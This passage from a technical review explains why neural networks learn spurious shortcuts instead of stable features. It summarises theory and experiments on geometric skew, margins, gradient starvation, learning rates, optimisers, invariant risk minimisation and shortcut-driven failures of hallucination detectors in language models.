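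This experiment resembles what happens when developers merge sources of different sizes. A large source in which the background usually matches the label could outweigh a small one in which it doesn't, even if the small source contains every kind of animal. Showing the minority examples more often during training would remove the statistical skew, but developers would have to know which examples those are.

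### Geometric skew

In the four-point task every cow has the same shape value, but real cows differ, and some are half hidden behind a fence. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier using only stable features needs larger weights to fit more examples. They found this for linear classifiers on two standard image collections, and a similar pattern for neural networks, where they measured how far the weights move from their starting values. They have not proved why this happens, but suspect that a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult examples.

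Fitting the majority usually takes larger weights than fitting the minority, because the majority has more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*. It lets a model keep its weights small by classifying most of the majority by background and using shape only as much as the minority requires.

Suppose, for example, that most cows have a shape value of 1, but one half-hidden cow on grass has a value of 0.1. The few cows on sand are all clearly visible. Camels have the same values with the signs reversed, and B = 1. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10 to give the half-hidden cow a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier instead gives shape a weight of 1.82 and background a weight of 0.82, for a norm of about 2. It classifies every training example correctly. But if the half-hidden cow were on sand, its score would be 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, and the classifier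 would label it a camel, although shape alone would still give the right answer.

The general theorem bounds the spurious weight using the ratio r between two norms: the norm needed to fit only the minority by stable features, and the norm needed to fit everything that way. With B = 1, and leaving out small correction terms, the bounds are:

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 0.1, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9, and the actual value is 0.82. The bounds are loose, but they are informative when r is close to 0 or 1. When the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole set, r is close to 1 and the spurious weight must be close to zero. When the minority is tiny, r is close to zero and the spurious weight must be at least nearly 1. Reversing the background then lowers a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into a mistake.

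Unlike statistical skew, this failure does not go away with longer training, because the max-margin classifier itself uses the background. Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated it outside image recognition with obesity data. They made public transport use correlate with the label by keeping 581 people for whom the two agreed and 10 for whom they did not. A max-margin classifier trained on this data scored 99.5% on test cases where transport use agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. The same method classified every test case correctly when trained on the original data, which had little correlation between the two.

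Geometric skew can also cause failures when the feature is uncorrelated with the label. In one test, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish, so colour was independent of the animal. Yet a network trained on these photographs lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test image was greenish. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is itself a copy of the picture. The copy's sign flips between bluish and greenish images, so a rule based on it works for nearly all the training set and fails on the rest. The pooled covariance between colour and label is zero, so checking it would not reveal the problem. If the greenish pictures had come from a different camera, an analyst who knew this could at least have tested them separately.

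### Wide margins and memorised noise

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classification. The loss falls as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, so training continues to widen margins after the model classifies every training example correctly. For linear models, this leads towards the max-margin classifier.

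Their task adds columns of random noise to the four-point task. Each example has a stable feature equal to the label, a spurious feature of strength B that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features unrelated to the label. With B = 10 and 300 features in total, they trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% on the test. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

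The classifier used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the minority. Each minority example has its own random noise, so weights on the noise columns can correct the prediction for every minority example. Those weights don't help with new examples. On new data, accuracy was about 90% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

This solution can need smaller weights than a classifier that uses only the stable feature, which needs a norm of 1. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 of them in the minority, and 1,000 noise columns. The spurious feature is strong, so a weight of about 0.2 on it is enough for the majority. The noise weights that correct the minority have a norm of roughly 0.4. The combined norm is less than half that of the stable-feature classifier. Memorisation needs only small weights here because each example's noise, added up over many columns, is distinctive.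 Small weights on that noise raise the example's margin a great deal and hardly affect the others.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the stable one when the minority is small enough, the spurious feature is strong enough and there are enough noise columns. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance.

Their remedy is *margin control*, which changes the scoring rule to penalise margins beyond a certain size. The rationale is that the stable feature can give every example the same margin. In their linear task, with fewer features than examples, they proved that no classifier that also uses other features can do this. Requiring equal margins gives more equations than unknown weights, and the only solution is to put all the weight on the stable feature.

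They tested four such rules on real data. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score. The table gives worst-group accuracy for this rule and for ordinary pooled training, averaged over two runs. For the last two columns, they chose settings such as the learning rate without using group labels.

| | Ordinary, tuned with group labels | Penalty, tuned with group labels | Ordinary, tuned without | Penalty, tuned without |
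|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond or not (celebrity photographs) | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Toxic or not (online comments) | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The gains support the idea that large margins contribute to the problem in real networks too, but the worst groups still do poorly, so margins may not be the whole explanation.

### Gradient starvation

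The same penalty had already appeared under another name, with a different justification. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

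Under cross-entropy, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. An example classified correctly with 99% confidence pulls one-fiftieth as hard as one at 50%. If grass is enough to classify most cow pictures with confidence, those pictures soon contribute little to learning shape, even though they all contain it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows learns nothing more from the book, even though the games in it would have been enough to learn chess.

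Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and training examples contain some of both. Their proof covers two classes and two features, and it assumes a very wide network, as Fazla and Hashemi do.

They also give a simple demonstration with points on a plane. A small network separated two classes with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not change this, nor did several standard adjustments, including a different training algorithm.

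Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, is the penalty on squared scores. In theory, it makes the model learn each feature independently of the others. On the celebrity photographs, a version with settings tuned separately for each class raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%. The 40% baseline is far below the 73% that Puli and colleagues reported for the same task. Tuning probably explains much of the gap, because they found that the choice of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could change the baseline by more than 20 points.

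Pezeshki and colleagues also used coloured digits from two merged environments, in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, compared with only 10% in the test data. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary pooled training and 68.4% with the penalty, although they used the test environment to choose the penalty's strength. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour was the better predictor in the pool. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape was right only 75% of the time. A model with the lowest pooled error would have used colour even without starvation. The penalised network had also learned colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary network when shown only colours. But it was less confident about them, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

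Starvation can also be useful. If the feature learned first holds everywhere, ignoring the weaker ones protects the model from overfitting.

### When the stable signal is harder to compute

In the easy task, both features were equally simple. Shape is usually harder for a network to compute than background colour, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the effect of such a difference in difficulty. In its task, the label depends on whether two yes/no features differ ("exclusive or", or XOR). Neither of these features predicts the label alone. A third, spurious feature agrees with the label in most examples, and all the others are noise. The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, trained in the ordinary way on cross-entropy, and does not assume that the network behaves almost linearly.

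At the first gradient step, a linear classifier starting from zero gets no push towards either of the two stable features, because each has zero covariance with the label. A network with random starting weights does get a push towards the right combination of the two, but it is weaker than the push towards the spurious feature by a factor of about the square root of the number of features. Both signals then grow exponentially, with the spurious one far ahead. The spurious feature soon gives most examples a comfortable margin, and from then on the growth of the stable signal is exponentially suppressed.

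LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained on data with a spurious feature, using as much data as it would need to learn XOR without one, classifies almost all of the majority correctly and almost all of the minority incorrectly. The theorem requires an extreme correlation, in which the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

With a minority of constant size, the network can recover. The spurious feature grows only until its margin equals the log odds of the majority (ln 9, or about 2.2, if the minority is 10%), where the gradients from the two groups balance. A calibrated predictor given only the background would have the same confidence. The network still gets the minority examples badly wrong at this margin, so they continue to pull it towards the true rule.

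In a simplified model with a single unit, the stable signal then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share. The rate is about 0.40 for a minority of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. A network might therefore learn the stable signal from a small source that contradicts a large one, but only if training lasts long enough. In simulations with a sufficiently large minority, the network later learned XOR but also kept the spurious feature in a separate set of units.

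### Noise, parameters and the choice of optimiser

Researchers often blame shortcuts on *overparameterisation*, having more adjustable weights than training examples. Puli and colleagues dispute this, because their linear classifier learned a shortcut with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Their result only partly contradicts the usual explanation, since their theorem still requires considerably more noise columns than minority examples. The classifier can therefore memorise the minority, though not the whole training set, and the number of noise columns relative to minority examples seems to be what matters.

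Puli and colleagues also object that Nagarajan and colleagues don't distinguish reliance on shape from reliance on noise. A classifier can give some weight to the background and still get every example right, as it does in a case Puli and colleagues construct. The criticism is fair, because the theorem only bounds the spurious weight. However, the task Puli and colleagues use seems to be an instance of geometric skew. If shape and noise together count as the non-spurious features, fitting the minority alone takes very small weights and fitting all the examples takes larger ones. Without the noise columns, the task becomes the four-point one, in which the max-margin classifier ignores the background.

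They disagree with Pezeshki and colleagues about why the penalty works. In the linear task with noise columns, the penalty works even though one of the assumptions behind gradient starvation fails, a result explained by equal margins but not by the starvation theorem. This doesn't rule out starvation in other settings, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof contains something very like it.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that wide margins are not the only major cause either. They study linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples. Squared error discourages margins above 1, but they find that features of larger clusters still have more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster's feature gets a weight of π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's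 share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0, both get 1.

This limits the case for margin control. Equal margins select the stable feature if that feature has exactly the same value for every cow. When its value varies between cows, no linear classifier can give them all the same margin, and group size matters again.

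The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on a spurious feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On artificial data with a complex stable feature and a simple spurious one, plain gradient descent relied heavily on the spurious feature, while Adam made more use of the stable one and had higher test accuracy. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large steps also reduce reliance on spurious features. In a network trained on coloured digits, reliance on colour built up and then fell sharply after single large updates, presumably caused by mistakes on minority examples. Puli and colleagues give a related explanation, that large steps make training unstable and so keep margins from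 growing.

Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay to counter statistical skew, because it brings a classifier to the max-margin solution much faster. That helps only if the max-margin solution ignores the background. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find that the same kind of penalty can create reliance on a spurious feature. In their linear regression setting, the outcome depends only on the core features and noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. They measure reliance by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones, like replacing a boat at sea with a truck, and checking whether the prediction still follows the original label.

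With more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the expected reliance on spurious features is zero. Adding the penalty moves some weight to the spurious features, because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over correlated features. In the models that Bombari and Mondelli analyse, overparameterisation acts as an additional penalty, an effect that could not have been observed in the linear task of Puli and colleagues. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out pooled data will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the spurious features.

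## Controlled experiments: which signal a network learns first

Researchers cannot easily tell what a network has learned from real photographs of cows and camels, because nobody can list all the features that distinguish the two. They therefore build datasets in which they design both a stable signal and a spurious one. They can then break the link between one signal and the label, leave the other link intact, and measure how much accuracy falls. Most of these experiments use ordinary neural networks, while the theorems about gradient descent cover only simplified ones. However, the tasks in the experiments are artificial.

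### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck. Either half was nearly enough to classify the image. Given only the photographs, one of their networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

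They trained four standard image networks on the joined images. To test which half mattered, they replaced the digit in each test image with a random one, so that it no longer related to the label, and then did the same with the photographs. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' scores to chance, while replacing the photographs had essentially no effect, so the networks had learned nothing from the photographs that affected their answers.

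In this dataset the digit and the photograph always indicate the same class, so there are no minority groups, and a network that uses only the digits makes no errors for training to correct. A second experiment is more informative because the simple feature is sometimes wrong. Each example is a list of numbers. One is a simple feature, for which a single threshold gives the right class 95% of the time. The others are complex features, for which the two classes alternate across seven bands of values. Any one complex feature gives the right class every time, but using it takes six thresholds.

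Small networks trained on this data used only the simple feature and were right on about 95% of test examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100%. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even on in-distribution data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and two other training settings did not help, and neither did averaging several networks. Training accuracy was above 98%, higher than the simple feature alone allows, so the networks had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did.

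Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their findings hold for natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) extends the concern to balanced data without obvious shortcuts, where a network can still do worse on groups whose examples are more complex for it.

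### Easy features and reliable features

In *What shapes feature representations?*, from the same month, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some of their datasets, two of these features identified the class perfectly. After training, they tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could recover each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was much easier to recover than shape when those two were the predictive pair, and shape was easier to recover than texture. In some layers, the less recoverable feature of the pair was harder to recover than it had been before training.

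The ranking was the same in untrained networks, whose random weights already preserve colour better than shape and shape better than texture. Checking an untrained network is therefore a way to estimate, with little compute, which feature will dominate after training. However, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers, so this experiment doesn't directly show which features the networks used.

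Another of their experiments does, using examples with 32 yes/no inputs. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one that requires an "exclusive or", the same kind of feature as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem. Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's agreement between 50% and 100%. They then made each feature uninformative in turn to measure how much the network depended on the other.

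When the easy feature was close to useless, the network used the hard one, which shows that it could learn the hard feature. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, even though using the hard feature alone would have produced half as many errors. The experiment was small, with 256 training examples and five runs per setting.

The picture experiments suggest that this effect has a limit, since a large gap in predictivity can outweigh a difference in availability. When one feature always identified the class and another did so only some of the time, networks strengthened the reliable feature. The partly reliable one usually became no easier to recover than before training, unless it matched the class about 90% of the time.

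### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, introduced the term "availability" and designed data in which they could change it without changing predictivity. Each example started as two numbers, a core (stable) feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often than that. They spread both over 100 inputs and multiplied the shortcut by a constant, which made it vary over a wider range without making it a better predictor.

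A network should make some use of the shortcut here, because the core feature is imperfect and the two together can predict better than either alone. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the data. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, that classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. They defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

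When the features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks that had to extract the core feature from a more tangled form. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this contrast for simplified networks.

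This does not contradict the results of Nagarajan and colleagues or Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifiers relied on a strong background under other conditions. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap and there are no noise columns, so a linear model can cancel the amplification by giving the shortcut a smaller weight.

They repeated the experiment with drawings of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly indicated the label. A standard network, ResNet18, relied too much on the circle when it covered more of the picture, even if its colour was the less reliable cue. Size alone may therefore partly explain why networks use backgrounds. The researchers also found too much reliance on the spurious feature in photographs. In bird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped. In celebrity portraits, the spurious feature was smiling.

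*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a similar comparison, scoring shortcut bias as half the difference between two features' contributions. It also notes that the field still lacks a common formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### A hundred marked images

Every example in these experiments contained the spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied a rare one. They drew a line through the centre of 100 training pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The marked pictures made up 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. After training a network, they drew the same line on every test picture of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

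The result depended on which 100 pictures they marked. They had trained a network on unmarked pictures and ranked the pictures by the network's error on each one early in training, as a measure of how hard the object was to recognise. When they marked the 100 easiest pictures, the line caused almost no mistakes in the test, even when it was large, but when they marked the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly all the test pictures. The network's reliance on the line increased more than proportionally with difficulty.

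They also tracked how much the network relied on the line during training. With the easy pictures, the network learned the line within the first few passes through the data but later stopped relying on it. With the hard pictures, its reliance stayed the same or grew in the second half of training. The network learned the spurious signal first in both cases, so early learning alone does not determine whether a network ends up with a shortcut.

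This fits the idea of geometric skew, with the hard pictures corresponding to the half-hidden cow on grass. It also means that a source's size can be a poor guide to its influence. Just a few hundred scans from one hospital could create a shortcut if they are blurred and carry a distinctive mark.

Mulchandani and Kim found a similar pattern in a more natural task, telling men from women in celebrity photographs. About 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did, and the network made many mistakes on women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses greatly reduced these mistakes, but removing as many as 97% of those pictures, starting with the easiest, did not help.

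Existing methods try to find the pictures that contain a spurious feature by checking which ones a network learns early. They failed here, even when half the men wore glasses, because the pictures with glasses were not noticeably easier to learn than the rest.

Removing the examples that contain a rare spurious pattern may not help once a network has learned it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers continued training such networks for 70 passes without those examples, and reliance on the pattern hardly changed in any of three datasets. A method designed to approximate retraining without the deleted examples did no better.

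### Learning rate

The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* gives the most extensive evidence about its effect. The researchers trained several types of network at many learning rates, usually until training accuracy reached 100%, then tested them on data in which the spurious feature had no relation to the label. The table gives each network's lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried. Higher rates generally gave higher test accuracy.

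| Task (spurious feature) | Minority share in training | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (colour) | 2.5% | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit (colour) | 2.5% | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digit (colour) | 2.5% | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Left digit (brighter right digit) | 2.5% | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph (attached digit) | 10% | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

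The last row is a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' joined images. A network that used only the attached digit would score 10% on this test, so even the network with the worst result made some use of the photograph. Shah and colleagues found a more extreme effect, probably because the digit here did not match the photograph's class in one training image in ten. But accuracy was below 50% even at the best learning rate.

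For coloured digits, the learning rate made more difference in the larger networks. Experiments meant to settle the dispute about overparameterisation could therefore mislead if they compare a small and a large network at a single learning rate. However, the networks were not all tested over the same range of learning rates, so the table is not an exact comparison of sizes.

Other settings had similar effects. On coloured digits, ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% when only the batch size (the number of examples per step) changed, and from 68% to 91% when only the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) changed. The benefit of large steps seems to arise early. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, nearly all of it remained when the researchers switched to a small learning rate after 1,000 steps.

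The proposed explanation is that a network first learns the spurious feature, whatever the learning rate. Large steps then make its scores grow quickly, so it soon gives confident wrong answers on minority examples. Cross-entropy penalises these answers heavily, so minority examples dominate the updates as if they made up more of the data. Test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss from minority examples during training, which supports this explanation.

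That evidence is only correlational. But the researchers also tested Puli and colleagues' margin-based explanation, which implies that majority and minority examples should have more similar average losses at high learning rates. In two of the digit tasks, the losses were more similar at low learning rates, so margins can't be the whole explanation.

### Optimisers and four paired environments

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, created four environments with the same labels, the same stable features and the same 3,000 columns of noise. Each environment also has 60 spurious features, each active in only some of the examples. The environments differ only in the correlation between the sign of these features and the label, which is 0.9, 0.5, 0 or −0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the sign agrees with the label about 95% of the time.

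They trained a linear classifier on one environment at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows test accuracy when they chose the training settings using only held-out data from the training environment.

| Correlation in training | Tested at 0.9 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0 | Tested at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 79.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
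| 0 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| −0.5 | 85.0% | 91.3% | 96.2% | 98.6% |

The stable features were as easy to use as the spurious ones and always had the correct sign when active. But each was active in at most 20% of examples, so the spurious features could add information. The classifier trained at a correlation of 0.9 lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation reversed. The one trained at zero correlation had nearly the same accuracy in every environment, giving up less than two points where the spurious features were most useful.

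Zhang and Liu did not train on pooled data. Merging the four environments in equal parts would give an average correlation of about 0.225, and none of it would come from differences between environments, because the labels are the same in all four. A classifier trained on this pool would probably perform between those in the second and third rows, and better than one trained on the first environment alone.

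Zhang and Liu mainly studied the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of its average recent squared gradient, which gives relatively large steps to weights whose gradients have been small. They replaced the square root, an exponent of 0.5, with exponents from −0.5 to 0.5. An exponent of zero removes this adjustment, and a negative exponent reverses it. They made 420 training runs, using 21 exponents, five learning rates and four environments.

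The exponent with the best accuracy in the other environments fell by almost 0.3 for every tenfold increase in the learning rate. It was between 0.25 and 0.5 at the lowest rate and slightly negative at the highest. At the highest rate, positive exponents still did better on held-out data from the training environment. Tuning the exponent on in-distribution data can therefore give worse results when the correlation changes, as with the penalty on large weights that Bombari and Mondelli studied.

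The effect was small, though, and the training data mattered much more than the optimiser. At the highest learning rate, the best negative exponent improved average accuracy in the other environments by 0.05 to 0.87 percentage points over the best non-negative one. For the classifier trained at 0.9, no combination of exponent and learning rate raised accuracy in the worst environment above 80.6%.

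Zhang and Liu used one random seed, and 92% of the runs were still improving when training ended. Some of the differences between settings may therefore reflect learning speed rather than which features the network favours. *The Rich and the Simple* reported better results for Adam, but its stable feature was more complex than its spurious one, whereas both kinds of feature have the same form in Zhang and Liu's experiments. Whether Adam helps probably depends on how complex the stable feature is relative to the spurious one.

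### Surnames and invented people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, applied the same approach to language models. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six facts such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined a given fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on short texts describing half of these people and held out others for testing.

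The researchers tested whether *hallucination detectors* still work as ρ increases. These methods try to recognise when a model has made up an answer, for example by measuring its uncertainty about each word or by training a classifier on its internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers further trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented biographies.

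They also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in the training texts. As ρ increased, the models gave this reply less often when asked about such people and recalled fewer facts about people who were in the texts, and larger models did no better.

Unlike the image experiments, this task requires the network to memorise individual examples, because a person's birth city is a fact about that person. In the task of Puli and colleagues, memorising examples was a failure. The surname is a shortcut that lets the network guess the city instead of remembering it. If new people follow the same pattern, a guess based on the surname will often be right when ρ is high, so confidence in it is partly justified. But the model's confidence no longer shows whether it has any information about the particular person.

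Researchers cannot set ρ directly in existing language models, so Wang and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5, factual questions and measured how often the subjects of each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often the subjects appeared together, the higher the models' stated confidence and the more consistent their answers. In the two models on which the researchers could run all their detectors, detection also became less accurate as the subjects appeared together more often, and it was barely better than chance for the most strongly linked questions. This agrees with the controlled experiment but is weaker evidence, because strongly linked subjects may differ from others in many ways.

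### Conditions that affect which signal wins

Two of the conditions in the table below, the size of the minority and the gap in predictivity, are hard to separate. If the stable signal is always right, the minority is exactly the set of examples in which the spurious signal is wrong, so making the minority smaller also narrows the gap.

| Condition | What researchers varied | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
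|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivity gap | Hermann and Lampinen and Hermann and colleagues changed how often the spurious feature was right | A smaller gap increases reliance on the spurious feature, which can win before the gap closes | Firm: the same result in several kinds of data |
| Ease of extraction | Shah and colleagues changed complexity; Hermann and colleagues changed scale, size in the picture and depth of encoding | Networks rely more on the easier feature | Firm for artificial data; supported by edited photographs |
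| Size of the minority | Zhang and Liu changed the spurious correlation and kept everything else the same | A smaller minority increases reliance | Firm in direction, but Mulchandani and Kim show that a few hard examples can matter more than their number |
| Noise in the stable signal | None of these experiments varied it alone; it was 10% for Hermann and Lampinen and zero for Shah and colleagues | Shortcuts occur even without noise; more noise should make them worse | Weak: the expected direction comes from theory |
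| Learning rate | *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* compared rates across tasks and networks | Larger steps usually reduce reliance | Fairly firm for image networks; the cause is disputed |
| Optimiser | Zhang and Liu changed how Adam scales its steps | Depends on the learning rate and probably on the complexity of the stable signal | Weak: small effects, one seed and a linear model |
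| Pretraining | Hermann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues repeated some tests with pretrained models | Pretraining does not remove the problem; whether it reduces it is unclear | Weak: neither isolated the effect of pretraining |

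## Controlled experiments: training with and without environment labels

The experiments in the last section varied the signals, the networks and the training settings, but none of their training methods used environment labels, which record the environment each example came from. If pooling hides the evidence against a spurious signal, a method that uses these labels should do better. Researchers have tested this mostly on artificial data, where they can set how much the signal's strength differs between environments.

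### Colored MNIST

The usual test is Colored MNIST, the coloured digits from the gradient starvation experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each MNIST image 0 if its digit was 4 or lower and 1 otherwise, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour does not match the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

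Both labels are about equally common in every environment, so the link between colour and label is present within each one and only its strength varies, as with grass. In an equal pool of the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. When colour and shape disagree, colour is correct in about 65% of cases, so the most accurate classifier for the pool always predicts from colour. Its accuracy is 85% on the pool and 10% on the test environment.

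| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The pooled network did slightly better than 85% in training, presumably because it memorised some images. Its test result shows that it followed colour most of the time. The greyscale result shows that the network could learn shape when there was no colour to use.

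### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides a model into two parts, a representation that summarises the image and a classifier that turns the summary into a prediction. It trains the model to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. With the usual loss functions, this means that images with the same summary must have the same average label in every environment where that summary occurs. Colour does not meet this condition, because a red digit has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape meets it, because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both. A summary that is identical for all images would also meet the condition, so the method minimises the ordinary prediction error as well.

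Imposing the condition exactly is hard, because every candidate representation requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They multiply the model's scores by a number w and ask whether the error in an environment would change if w moved slightly away from 1. Training minimises the sum, over environments, of:

error + λ × (slope of the error at w = 1)²

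The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making all the predictions more confident, or all less confident, would not improve them.

A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. With cross-entropy, the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, so IRM penalises the model in both environments. In the merged data the slopes cancel, and 85% appears to be the right confidence.

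However, the published comparison favours IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) notes that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in both the training and test environments, but chose the settings for pooled training arbitrarily. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters on a benchmark version of the task. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, IRM scored 52.0% and pooled training 51.5%. With settings chosen on test data, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. In effect, the test data served as an additional environment in which the correlation was reversed. These figures are not comparable with the table because the benchmark averages over several choices of test environment.

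The choice of training environments matters too. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) trained with IRM on one environment where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and another where it agreed 10% of the time. Test accuracy rose to about 73%, as high as when training on greyscale images.

### Patchwork solutions and the AND-mask

In Colored MNIST, the same shortcut works in both training environments. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) studies data in which each environment has its own shortcut. The paper's version of the chess comparison has two books of puzzles, one with red arrows and the other with handwritten solutions. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and the handwriting in the other.

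Their artificial data has two classes. Two of the inputs place each example on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each class, and this pattern is the same in every environment. Another 32 inputs provide the shortcut. Within an environment, all examples of one class have the same random list of 32 numbers, and all examples of the other class have those numbers with the signs reversed. Each environment has a different list. In the test data, the 32 numbers are random for every example, so they are unrelated to the class.

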